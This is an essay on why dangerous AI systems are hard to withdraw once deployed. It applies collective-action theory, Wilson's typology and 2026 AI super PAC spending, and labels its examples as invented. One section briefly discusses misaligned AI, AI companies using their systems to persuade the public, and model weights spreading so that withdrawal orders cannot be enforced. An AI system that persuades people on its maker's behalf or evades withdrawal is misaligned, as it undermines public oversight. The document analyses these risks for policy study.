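# Concentrated losses and diffuse benefits in the politics of withdrawing AI

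## What withdrawing AI means and who gains and loses

Withdrawing an AI system means ending or suspending its use after it has gone into service. Its maker, an organization that uses it, or a government can do this. When a system turns out to be dangerous, the parties that would lose by its removal, such as the company selling it or a firm that built its products on it, mostly know who they are and what they would lose. The benefit of removal is spread over a whole population and may consist of a disaster that never happens. As a result, a dangerous system can stay in use even when a majority wants it withdrawn.

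American opinion in 2026 gives some idea of the gap. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an Associated Press-NORC poll in which 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it too slow. About 8 in 10 called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A poll in Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) found two-thirds support for a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, roughly AI that exceeds human cognitive ability, and pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. Yet Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass in a Congress that had so far done little to restrain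 the industry.

Wanting AI to develop more slowly is different from wanting to give up a system one already uses, so these numbers may overstate support for withdrawal. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, on a poll from September 2026, reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it. On other issues, though, even clear majorities have lost. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a chapter of the textbook *The Political Analyst's Toolkit*, gives the example of stronger background checks at American gun shows, which Congress voted down several times although about 80% of both Democrats and Republicans favoured them. The chapter attributes these defeats to the National Rifle Association, which can reward and punish politicians in a way that the checks' supporters cannot.

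### Four kinds of withdrawal

Withdrawals differ in who decides. A company may retire one of its own models. OpenAI (2026) retired GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, having removed and restored it once before. A government may order a model offline, as the United States did in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order forced the company to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all customers. A public agency may cancel a system that it runs or rents. The Los Angeles Police Department stopped using PredPol, software that predicted where crimes would happen, in 2020. States may also halt a whole class of systems, as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) does with "nudification" applications, which produce intimate images of real people without their consent.

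A withdrawal can be temporary. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that access to the two Anthropic models would begin returning on July 1, less than three weeks after the order.

The EU's AI Act defines "withdrawal" more narrowly. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, it means measures that keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while "recall" means taking a system out of service, or disabling it, once the organizations that use it already have it. All four examples above are closer to recall. A third kind of measure, such as deciding not to release a model or pausing the training of new ones, restrains development and takes nothing away from present users. Most of the Sanders-Casar bill is of this kind.

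The stakes in each kind of withdrawal sort roughly as follows, though particular cases will depart from the pattern.

| Withdrawal | Party | Stake for each | How certain | Organized beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company retires a model | Loses: users attached to the model | Small for most, large for a few | Certain | Rarely |
| | Gains: the company, which can concentrate on newer models | Moderate | Fairly certain | Yes |
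| Government orders a model offline | Loses: the maker, and firms that built on the model | Large | Certain and immediate | Yes |
| | Loses: ordinary users | Small if they can switch | Certain | No |
| | Gains: rival makers | Moderate | Likely, while the order covers one company | Yes |
| | Gains: the public | Small, unless the feared harm would have occurred | Disputed | No |
| Public agency cancels a system | Loses: the vendor, and officials who rely on the system | Large for the vendor | Certain | Usually |
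| | Gains: people whom the system scores or watches | Large for those it wrongly flags | Certain for past victims, uncertain for future ones | Sometimes, through civil rights groups |
| States halt a class of systems | Loses: makers, investors and suppliers | Very large | Certain | Yes |
| | Loses: users and employers that depend on the systems | Grows with use | Certain | Partly |
| | Gains: everyone exposed to the harm | From slight to life itself | Certain if the harm is already happening, speculative if it is a future catastrophe | Mostly not |

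Companies routinely retire old models, but this is weak evidence that withdrawing a dangerous system would be easy. The top rows of the table suggest why. In those cases the company makes the decision, collects most of the gain and has a replacement ready. OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o to focus on the models most people use, and did not cite danger as a reason. Further down the table, someone else makes the decision, and the company that made the system loses the most instead of gaining the most.

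### Concentrated, organized and certain are three different things

An interest can be concentrated without being organized or certain, and these three properties call for different remedies. People who write about special interests often use the three terms interchangeably.

A *concentrated loss* falls on few parties and is large for each of them. A *diffuse benefit* is spread over so many people that none of them gains enough individually to justify the effort of pursuing it. The contrast concerns only how much each party stands to gain or lose. The standard example is the American sugar subsidy, which costs each consumer a little and pays a tiny number of growers a great deal.

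*Assessing the Lay of the Land* defines a politically organized group as one that understands its interests, can turn them into a practical programme, can act collectively for it, and can reward or punish politicians. People with a large stake may lack all of this. People with rare diseases stood to gain their health, or their lives, from government support for drugs that were too unprofitable to develop, but until fairly recently they were seldom organized, and Representative Henry Waxman and other politicians had to help them organize. American retirees, by contrast, number in the tens of millions and are among the best-organized groups in the country. The economist Mancur Olson gave the usual explanation for why large groups fail to organize, which is that members free-ride, each leaving others to provide a good that all will enjoy anyway. But this is a tendency, and the retirees have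 evidently overcome it.

A *speculative benefit* is a gain that depends on a disputed probability, such as avoiding a catastrophe. Suppose that withdrawing a system would prevent a harm of size *H* that otherwise has probability *p*. The expected benefit is *p* × *H*. If two people agree on how bad the harm would be, but one puts *p* at 1 in 10 and the other at 1 in 1,000, their estimates of the benefit differ by a factor of 100. The company's lost revenue, by contrast, shows up in its accounts. A speculative stake can still be large for every individual, since each person could lose everything in a large enough catastrophe.

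A woman whose colleague has run her photograph through a nudification app has a concentrated and certain stake in the app's withdrawal, but most likely no organization to represent her. The people who would benefit from a withdrawal that averts a catastrophe have a stake that is diffuse, speculative and unorganized, so the two cases should not be expected to go the same way. Better organization might help in both cases, but it would do little to settle an argument about *p*, which requires evidence.

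### Wilson's four kinds of politics

The political scientist James Q. Wilson based a classification of regulatory politics on the first of these contrasts. Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation* recounts that Wilson sent students into government agencies in the late 1970s to test economic theories of regulation, especially "capture" theory, according to which agencies end up serving the industries they regulate. Wilson thought these theories were misguided. In the conclusion of the resulting book, published in 1980, he developed an alternative based on who loses and who gains from a policy, in which capture is one of four possibilities. The examples below come from Stanford GSB's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001), a business-school handout.

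| | Benefits concentrated | Benefits diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs concentrated** | Interest-group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing tax loopholes) |
| **Costs diffuse** | Client politics (river and harbour projects) | Majoritarian politics (welfare increases) |

In client politics a small group benefits and everyone else loses a little, usually without noticing. In interest-group politics identifiable winners fight identifiable losers, as when cable companies fight satellite providers. In majoritarian politics the gains and losses are both spread widely. In entrepreneurial politics, the reverse of client politics, a few parties would lose and everyone else would gain a little. It is named after the political entrepreneur, the politician or campaigner who has to take up the cause because the beneficiaries will not.

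Withdrawing a dangerous AI system is typically a case of entrepreneurial politics, the worst of the four cells for anyone proposing a change. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* argues that such programmes usually do not pass, because their opponents have a monopoly on organization. There are exceptions, most famously the American tax reform of 1986. The chapter adds that politicians may respond to an unorganized public if they expect it to become angry enough to vote on the issue and to know whom to blame.

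The same chapter redraws Wilson's table with organized and unorganized groups on its axes instead of concentrated and diffuse stakes. It argues that politics helps decide where costs and benefits fall, so their distribution is not an independent cause. This is a fair point about AI, since legislators who order a withdrawal can exempt some users or compensate others, and will often do so because of who is lobbying them. Wilson's table is still useful for identifying which groups have a reason to fight over a withdrawal, and the chapter's version helps show which are organized enough to do so.

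The chapter gives defence against asteroids as one example of majoritarian politics. It would protect everybody from a catastrophe that is very unlikely on any given day, and no group is well organized in its favour or really opposes it. Withdrawing an AI system for fear of catastrophe would benefit much the same people, but an industry opposes it.

### How the scope of a withdrawal changes its politics

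Where a withdrawal falls in Wilson's table depends largely on how much it takes away. The June 2026 order covered one company, Anthropic, which maintained that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same capability that had worried the government. If so, its customers had alternatives and its competitors stood to gain, which could produce interest-group politics. Anthropic also argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt all new deployments by frontier developers. Whether or not that was right, under a broader withdrawal the rivals that would have gained customers lose too. The only gain left is the public's diffuse one, so the proposal moves into the entrepreneurial cell and faces a larger and richer opposition.

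If the scope widens again to all advanced AI in use, the losses fall on hundreds of millions of users as well as the companies. On Wilson's axes this begins to look majoritarian, because nearly everyone loses something and nearly everyone is safer. If the axes instead measure how organized the losers and winners are, it remains entrepreneurial, because the companies are organized and the public is not. The second reading seems the better guide to what would happen, since the companies' losses are no smaller when the public also loses.

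A narrow scope can reduce opposition. The European Union prohibited the supply of systems intended to produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. It prohibited the supply of other systems only where such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A company can therefore keep selling a general image generator if it adds reasonable safeguards. The makers of dedicated nudification applications lose their whole product, but they probably have few allies. The harm was also already occurring and had known victims, particularly women and children, so the case for the ban did not depend on a speculative benefit. Because the ban was both narrow and aimed at a present harm, we cannot tell from this case which mattered more.

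### Why this matters for misaligned AI

A misaligned AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. If training and testing fail to catch the problem before release, the obvious fallback is to withdraw the system, and plans that rely on this assume that someone will be able to do it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines the related assumption that governments could still restrain AI development if they came to see it as an unacceptable risk. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes fifteen ways governments could lose that option and grades each as reversible, difficult to reverse or almost impossible to reverse.

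Many of the fifteen are technical. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialized chips, but a cluster of a few can run the finished model. The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, take up about one terabyte for the top open models, and there is no known way to prove to another state that every copy is gone. Barnett therefore rates both developing and releasing a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Copies could still be running after a government had won the political fight over such a model and ordered it offline.

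Five of the pathways are political, and two of these concern domestic politics. One is societal dependence and public support, which Barnett rates "difficult" to reverse. As AI becomes part of the economy, the military and daily life, the most visible losses from restraint grow, even if the risks of carrying on are larger. People may come to value AI companions or medical advances, or the promise of them, though job losses and misuse could turn opinion against AI. The other pathway is the influence of AI companies, which Barnett rates "reversible". Their leaders tend to believe in the technology and can expect enormous personal rewards from it, and the companies may use their own systems to persuade people, in addition to ordinary lobbying.

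These grades are judgements, and the discussion of political feasibility gives no argument for rating company influence as more reversible than societal dependence. One plausible reason is that an election or a campaign-finance law can reduce a company's influence fairly quickly, whereas dependence is spread across many separate habits and contracts. In Barnett's table of how the pathways interact, company influence also makes the effects of societal dependence worse, so the more reversible problem worsens the less reversible one for as long as it lasts.

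Barnett is writing about restraint on new models and would prefer to let people keep using existing ones, partly because that makes restraint politically easier. Withdrawing existing models loses that advantage. If dependence makes it difficult to stop models that nobody uses yet, it ought to make it even harder to remove one that people rely on every day, at least where no close substitute is available. Barnett also finds no clear points of no return on any of these paths, and thinks governments may recognize a threshold only after crossing it. Evidence confirming a speculative benefit could then arrive when little can be gained by acting on it.

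## Why the losers organize and the beneficiaries do not

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson argued that people with a common interest often fail to band together to pursue it, and that large groups are often weaker than small ones as a result. Millions of people can want the same thing, and have more than enough money between them to get it, without any one of them having a reason to pay. Before the 1960s, many political scientists had assumed that a common interest was enough to make people organize, which would make large groups stronger than small ones.

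### Olson's argument

Olson wrote about goods that reach every member of a group, including members who did nothing to obtain them. A tariff on imported steel raises the income of every domestic steelmaker, even one that gave nothing to the campaign for it. Keeping an AI system on the market likewise helps everyone who earns money from it, and withdrawing a dangerous one helps everyone it might have harmed.

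Suppose the good is worth *V* to the whole group and costs *C* to obtain. One member receives a fraction *F* of the total gain. If that member pays the whole cost, it comes out ahead only when

*F* × *V* > *C*, which is the same as *F* > *C* / *V*.

The group as a whole gains whenever *V* exceeds *C*, which is a much easier condition to meet. If a good is worth ten times what it costs, the group would benefit from buying it, but a member will buy it alone only if they receive more than a tenth of its value. In a group of a million members who benefit equally, each receives only a millionth.

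Splitting the cost does not solve the problem, because each member faces the same comparison for a small contribution as for a large one. A $10 gift to a campaign with a million potential donors hardly changes its chances. If the others give enough, the member enjoys the result without paying, and if they give too little, the $10 achieves nothing. Either way, the member is better off keeping the money. This holds even when every member wants the campaign to succeed, so a group's failure to organize is poor evidence that its members do not care.

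Small groups overcome the free-rider problem most easily. In a group of five equal members, each gets a fifth of the benefit, so any one of them would pay alone for something whose total benefit is more than five times its cost. The five can also see who has not contributed. A larger group can overcome the problem too if its members are very unequal. Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough to buy the good alone. The smaller members then benefit without paying, which Olson described as an exploitation of the great by the small. Even a privileged group tends to spend too little, because the large member stops when another dollar would bring it less than a dollar, although that dollar might bring the whole group two.

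Large groups of equals need what Olson called selective incentives, which are rewards only for those who contribute or penalties only for those who don't. A union can make membership a condition of the job, and a professional association can sell its members insurance. AARP, the main organization of American retirees, offers insurance plans and travel discounts. People join for the discounts, and the lobbying is a by-product, which helps explain why retirees are so well organized.

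People who want a dangerous AI system withdrawn have no obvious equivalent, because an advocacy group cannot provide safety from a catastrophe only to its paid-up members. Companies are also already organized, an advantage the inequality leaves out. They have lawyers, budgets and staff whose job is to deal with the government, whereas people who fear the system must first find each other.

### An invented example

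The following numbers are fictitious. A government is considering whether to withdraw an AI system. The firms that make it or build on it would lose $20 billion, including $12 billion for one firm. Withdrawal would benefit 250 million adults by $200 each, for a total of $50 billion, so on a simple count of costs and benefits the government should withdraw the system. Either side can run a $100 million campaign that moves the chance of withdrawal by one percentage point in the direction it wants.

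For the largest firm, one percentage point of $12 billion is $120 million, so it pays for the $100 million campaign alone and expects a net gain of $20 million. The other firms have $80 million at stake between them and can let the largest firm pay. For an adult, one percentage point of $200 is $2, so no adult would pay for the campaign alone. Together the adults have $500 million at stake, five times the campaign's price, and 40 cents from each would cover it. The table assumes that each dollar given changes the odds by the same small amount.

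| | Largest firm | One adult | All adults together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss or gain from withdrawal | $12 billion | $200 | $50 billion |
| Value of one percentage point | $120 million | $2 | $500 million |
| Return to the giver on each dollar | $1.20 | $0.00000002 | $5 |

The firms' success here depends on one of them being very large. If twelve firms with $1 billion each at stake replaced the largest one, the campaign would be worth only $10 million to each. None would pay for it alone, so they would need a trade association that could make its members contribute. Industries often manage this, but not always.

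The public's $200 could also be a speculative benefit, such as the value of avoiding a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $200,000. If everyone instead put the chance at 1 in 100,000, withdrawal would be worth $2 to each adult. The campaign would then be worth $5 million to all of them together, so even a perfectly organized public would not pay $100 million for it.

Altruism works in the other direction. A rich donor who valued other people's gains at a quarter of their worth to them would see $125 million of value in the campaign and would pay for all of it. Gerald Marwell and Pamela Oliver argued in *The Critical Mass in Collective Action* (1993) that because the cost of many public goods does not rise with the number of people who enjoy them, a larger group is more likely to contain someone with the means and motive to provide one. They also questioned the assumption that every contribution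 adds the same amount. Legislators may ignore a petition until it has many signatures, and in such cases a core of early contributors can make it worthwhile for others to join.

### From groups to politicians

Olson explained which groups form, and several economists went on to ask how politicians would respond. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain the regulation they want and that it mainly benefits them. Sam Peltzman (1976) argued that politicians stop short of giving an industry everything it wants, because each further favour loses some votes among consumers. They grant favours only until the votes lost outweigh the support gained. Gary Becker (1983) modelled groups that compete by putting pressure on government, and concluded that wasteful policies meet more resistance because they cost the losers more than they bring the winners. On Becker's account, the system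 in the example should meet more resistance because it costs the public $50 billion and saves the firms only $20 billion. But in the same model a group's pressure also depends on how well it controls free-riding, which the firms do far better than the public.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies Olson and Stigler to AI and expects large technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them, which would entrench those companies against newcomers. Dickinson would rather leave AI to general law as courts develop it. If Dickinson is right about the large companies, they might well accept a procedure for withdrawing AI systems, provided that its criteria mostly caught other companies' products. The theory predicts that a firm will strongly oppose the withdrawal of its own system but will oppose withdrawal in general much less.

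Free-riding may also be only part of the explanation. Susanne Lohmann argued in 2003 that information matters more, because people tend to judge politicians by how they treat the interest those people know best. By one estimate, the American quota on sugar imports preserved 2,261 jobs at a cost of over $500,000 each, but the growers know who voted for it and shoppers do not. Similarly, an engineer whose product stopped working when an AI system was withdrawn would remember which legislators were responsible, while someone whom the withdrawal had saved from harm would never know it. This mechanism does not depend on campaign money, so limits on political spending would not remove it.

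### How well money predicts policy

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues, found that differences in resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful lobbying efforts. If Olson's and Stigler's theories were a complete explanation, the better-funded side should win most of the time. For the book, one of the largest studies of American lobbying, Baumgartner's team asked Washington lobbyists which issue they had most recently worked on and followed the resulting 98 issues from 1999 to 2002. Policy did not change on about 60% of them.

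One reason is that rich and poor organizations often take the same side, so the two sides of an issue differ less in wealth than the individual groups do. Another is that existing policy already reflects earlier fights, so an industry that has what it wants does not need to outspend anyone now. The study is therefore less encouraging for supporters of withdrawal than the 5% figure suggests. They may not need to match the industry's budget, but an AI system in use is part of the status quo, which usually survived in the study.

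The study was also too small to detect an effect like the one in the invented example. When about 40% of 98 issues end in change, chance alone can easily shift that share by five percentage points. The campaign in the example shifted the probability by one point and was still a good investment for the firm that paid for it. If firms with billions at stake are spending money to change probabilities slightly, we should expect a weak relation between money and outcomes.

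AI policy has too short a history for a test on this scale, but Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) made a small one in an appendix to *GPS-BENCH*, their study of how well language models can predict the effects of policy. They coded eleven AI measures for public salience, which they took from polls of 2024 and 2025, and for cost to industry, which they judged themselves. The table below gives the salience scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

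| Cost to industry | Adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Election-deepfake rules (0.85); ban on AI-voice robocalls (0.80); ban on non-consensual AI imagery (0.85) | Binding duties in place of voluntary commitments (0.50) |
| Medium | State anti-discrimination law (0.55); executive safety directive (0.50) | None |
| High | Transparency duties for general-purpose AI (0.50) | Frontier-model licence with liability (0.40); comprehensive federal law (0.50); binding frontier law (0.40); outright facial-recognition ban (0.53) |

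Four of the five measures with a high cost to industry failed, and five of the other six passed. All three measures with salience above 0.6 passed. Le and colleagues conclude that AI rules succeed when they address something the public worries about and do not cost the industry much.

With only eleven cases, a split at least this uneven would turn up about 7% of the time even if cost made no difference. The researchers could also already have known each measure's fate when they coded its cost, which may have influenced borderline judgements. A more serious problem for this report is that every measure with high salience had a low cost, so the list contains no case in which the public was very worried and the industry stood to lose a great deal. That case matters most for withdrawing a dangerous system. The closest thing to a broad withdrawal on the list, the outright ban on facial recognition,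 had middling salience and failed.

### AI companies enter American elections

The 2026 midterm campaign was the first in which AI companies and their investors spent heavily. They spent mainly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Two networks did most of the spending. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm for Republicans and another for Democrats.

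Leading the Future began in August 2025 with around $100 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. By April 2026, the network said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). The main committee's $25 million for the first quarter came entirely from Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm. This is close to Olson's privileged group, because a few donors with very large stakes funded a campaign for national rules in place of state ones, a policy that would help every AI developer in the country, and most developers could benefit without contributing. The policy had already failed in the Senate in 2025. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, reports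 the industry's argument that 50 different regimes would slow development and help China.

Public First started some months later to counter Leading the Future. The American public radio station WYSU (2026) reported that Anthropic announced a $20 million contribution in February to a related nonprofit, Public First Action. The company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while vast resources flowed to opponents of regulation. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic required that its money not go towards elections, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the Public First network. A restricted gift can still free other money for campaigning, so it is hard to tell how much of the network's election spending Anthropic made possible.

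Estimates of the totals differ with the date and what they include. Chenoweth (2026) reports in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that AI-focused committees had raised $107 million by mid-August and spent $55.5 million of it on federal races. White (2026) reports in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* that the committees had spent $79 million across 68 seats by election day, $50.2 million of it to help Democrats and $28.8 million to help Republicans. The cryptocurrency industry spent $170.5 million in the same elections, more than twice as much.

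### The Bores race

More than a quarter of the AI money went to one primary, for the Democratic nomination to a House seat in Manhattan. One candidate was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of advanced AI. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge counted $21.3 million from the two networks, out of $50.7 million that they spent on all primaries, while Fortune (2026) reported a total of $27 million.

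Bores, whom Leading the Future had targeted, lost. The side supporting him spent nearly twice as much as the side attacking him, so the amount spent did not decide the race. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and no AI company had spent heavily on his behalf. Fortune reported that on election night Lasher told both companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." The result therefore doesn't clearly show that the industry punished a legislator for regulating it, and other legislators may not take it as a warning.

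Leading the Future may not even have got a legislator who suits it better, since Lasher supports a moratorium on data centres and Bores does not. The commentator Dean Ball, quoted in an article on the website of the advocacy group Encode AI, suggested for this reason that Leading the Future should perhaps have backed Bores. It spent $8 million to replace one advocate of regulation with another, so either it made a mistake or it mainly wanted to frighten everyone else.

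If the aim was to frighten candidates, the early signs were poor. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) judged that the June primaries had far from silenced those who wanted AI safety rules, and that fundraising by Leading the Future and Public First had made AI a more visible issue for voters. That visibility is awkward for the industry, since a concentrated interest usually does best when few people are paying attention. The groups' fundraising may therefore have worked against them.

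### The November results

After the New York primary, the networks became more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and campaign-finance observers attributed this to growing public hostility towards data centres and AI. Stan reports that Leading the Future put about $10 million into the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent.

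Its largest expenditure on a competitive race was the $4.8 million that two affiliated committees spent supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most of the other Republicans that either side of the AI fight backed in close races also lost.

The safety side had mixed results. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counts Colorado's 8th district as a win for it, because Public First spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, who lost to Manny Rutinel. In Alabama, the same network spent $960,000 to help the Republican Rhett Marques through a primary, but Marques lost in November. In North Carolina's 1st district, Leading the Future spent $509,000 on Laurie Buckhout's primary campaign. The Guardrails Alliance, which calls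 itself a group of workers and activists, later spent $612,000 against Buckhout, who lost. The alliance is the closest example in the record of members of the diffuse public organizing on their own behalf.

White reports that candidates backed by crypto and AI committees had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the vote. Most of the money on the losing side was crypto money, including $64 million in a single Ohio Senate race, so the figure is weak evidence about AI. *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) also describes the night as a sweeping win for Democrats, so a Republican with AI backing who lost would quite possibly have lost without it.

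### What the money bought

The networks' win rates do not settle this question either, because they do not show how many of the candidates would have won anyway. In the primaries, 25 of the first 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported won, one lost, and two were still waiting for a vote. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how such a record came about for Fairshake, the crypto committee on which the AI networks modelled themselves. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

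Spending on a safe seat is unlikely to change who wins. White interprets it as a reward for loyal legislators and a way to inflate the success rate, which matters because much of these committees' leverage in Congress comes from fear of them. If so, the results would include bills that legislators decline to sponsor and hearings they decline to hold, which leave hardly any trace. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He was presumably thinking of elections and public opinion, where the spending has plainly failed, but neither measures whether legislators quietly drop bills.

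The amounts are also small compared with the stakes. For the invented firm with $12 billion to lose, spending $8.1 million, as Leading the Future did against Bores, would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of withdrawal by 0.07 of a percentage point. That effect is too small to detect in election results. So although the 2026 record is good evidence that AI money could not reliably decide contested races, it is weak evidence about whether the money was worth spending.

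*Strength in Numbers* (2012), by the political scientist Gunnar Trumbull, suggests why the money performed badly in public. It argues that diffuse groups such as patients, consumers and retirees win more often than Olson's theory implies, because people regard these groups' demands as legitimate and are suspicious of an industry that asks for something on its own behalf. The AI networks' advertising fits this argument. Fortune (2026) reported that in the Illinois primaries, advertisements from AI and crypto committees concentrated on opposition to President Trump and only occasionally alluded to those industries. Such advertisements can still help candidates friendly to the AI industry, but they don't persuade voters to like its product.

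The presence of AI money on both sides is the hardest fact to fit into a simple version of the theory. In Wilson's table, the politics had moved some way from entrepreneurial towards interest-group, with organized parties for and against regulation. Olson's model can accommodate this because Public First drew heavily on one company and people connected with it, who had the means to pay and their own reasons to do so, rather than raising 40 cents from each of 250 million adults. Those reasons may include both sincere concern about the risks and commercial interest. Molly White, the researcher whose tracker supplies many of these numbers, told WYSU that the fight mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic.

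How much such a sponsor would help the public get an AI system withdrawn depends on how far their interests overlap. Public First supports safeguards, and a company can favour safeguards on its whole industry while standing to lose billions from an order against its own models. Neither network campaigned to take a deployed system out of use. Anthropic might conceivably help pay for a campaign to withdraw an OpenAI model, but it probably wouldn't help pay for one to withdraw every frontier model, so the public would need another sponsor for that.

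### Support, concern and salience

Members of a diffuse group can put pressure on politicians with little effort by voting on the issue. People who are going to vote anyway can do this without giving money or attending a meeting, and politicians will notice if enough of them do. This depends on salience, the weight that an issue carries when someone chooses between candidates. Most polls on AI instead measure support for a policy or how worried people are, and a person can favour a pause on AI development while choosing a senator based on the cost of living.

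Most Americans told pollsters in 2026 that AI was developing too fast, so a politician who wants to regulate it has little to fear from public opinion. Asking how important it is for the government to keep AI under human control comes closer to measuring salience, but respondents could call any number of things extremely important. Pollsters could measure salience better by asking people to rank AI against prices, health care and immigration, or to name the country's most important problem without choosing from a list.

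Le and colleagues measured salience by levels of concern, which probably overstates how many people would base their vote on AI. In the polls they drew on, between 66% and 87% of respondents worried about deepfakes, 56% about job losses and 55% about bias. They gave frontier-model licensing, the policy on their list most relevant to catastrophe, a salience of only 0.40. People seem to worry most about harms they have seen or can easily picture, so a speculative benefit is at a disadvantage with voters as well as lobbyists.

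Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) found in July that candidates were not definitively winning or losing on AI alone. But in November, Stan reports, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and the public did not need to match the well-funded industry's spending to win.

Two features of those measures probably made the difference, and a withdrawal would often lack both. First, people near a proposed data centre expect specific local harms, such as noise or higher electricity bills, so their stake is concentrated and fairly certain. Second, a ballot measure puts the issue to voters separately, so it does not have to compete with the cost of living for their attention. Someone who wants a chatbot withdrawn because it might contribute to a catastrophe has no such local stake, and the United States has no national referendums where they could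 vote for it.

A disaster could raise the issue's salience very quickly. In a simulation by Le and colleagues, language models played politicians, voters and companies, and put the chance of passing a licence requirement for training frontier models at 8% in ordinary conditions and 82% after an attack on the electricity grid. These numbers are language models' guesses, and the researchers advise relying only on the direction and order of the changes. The direction is plausible, since a visible disaster would turn a speculative benefit into something voters could picture. But a majority that forms only after an attack is too late to prevent it, and the system stays in use until then.

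## How deployment creates groups that oppose withdrawal

Nobody depended on GPT-4o before OpenAI released it. The same is true of every AI system, so many of the people who would lose from its withdrawal become a group only after its release. A government that refuses to allow a new system disappoints its maker and some would-be customers, but if it withdraws the same system two years later, it also faces businesses that have reorganized around it, shareholders who paid for its expected profits, and suppliers with contracts to run it. Withdrawal is therefore harder than refusal, even if the danger is the same and the evidence for it is stronger.

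### Callander's race

Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes the regulation of a new industry as a race between policymakers, who are learning what harm the technology does, and the industry, which is growing into an interest group that can stop them from acting on what they learn. Policymakers could impose the best rules on a familiar technology before its industry became strong, but they don't yet know what the best rules for AI are. Laboratory tests are of limited help because most of a technology's effects on society appear once people use it. Wider use also makes the industry powerful.

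Callander measures power by the votes a group can deliver, directly or indirectly, and names four things that determine it. *Numbers* are the voters who work in the industry or in firms that supply it or buy from it. *Message* is how sympathetic the public is to the group. *Money* pays for campaigns. *Coverage* is where the votes are, since jobs spread over many closely fought districts can count for more than the same number of jobs in one safe city.

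Commercial growth adds unequally to AI developers' four political resources: money, numbers, geographic coverage and message. Developers have a great deal of money but employ relatively few people. Each business that adopts their systems adds to their numbers and, because such businesses are everywhere, to their coverage. Their message is poor, judging by the November votes on data centres. Callander cites the cryptocurrency industry as a warning, because it used its largest firms' enormous valuations to become the biggest political contributor in the 2024 American elections.

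The probabilities in the next table are invented. In this example, a government reviews an AI system once and withdraws the system only if it knows about the harm and still has the power to act.

| Time of review | Chance of knowing the harm | Chance of still being able to act | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Midway | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Late | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |

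The chance of withdrawal is highest at the middle review. Waiting until the late review nearly doubles the chance that the government knows of the harm, but it loses power faster than it gains knowledge. With a standing power to withdraw, it could act at any of the three points, as soon as it learned of the harm. It would have a 0.2 chance of learning early, a 0.3 chance of learning midway and a 0.4 chance of learning late, so the chance of withdrawal would be 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44, which is higher than a single review could achieve at any of those points.

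Multiplying the two chances assumes that they are independent, which is probably too pessimistic about the late review, because proof of serious harm would win over some legislators whom the industry had persuaded. On the other hand, the table leaves out the harm that people suffer while the government waits. Callander's chapter is a verbal argument without data, so we can't use it to work out where the peak lies for AI or whether we have passed it.

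### Why a firm fights harder to keep a system than to get it

An explanation of the growing opposition has to show how having a policy changes what its beneficiaries will do. Coate and Morris (1995) argue in *Policy Persistence* that an explanation is seriously incomplete if it says only that people organize once they have something to defend. If farmers can organize to keep a subsidy, they could presumably have organized to obtain it, and it would exist today whether or not an earlier government had introduced it.

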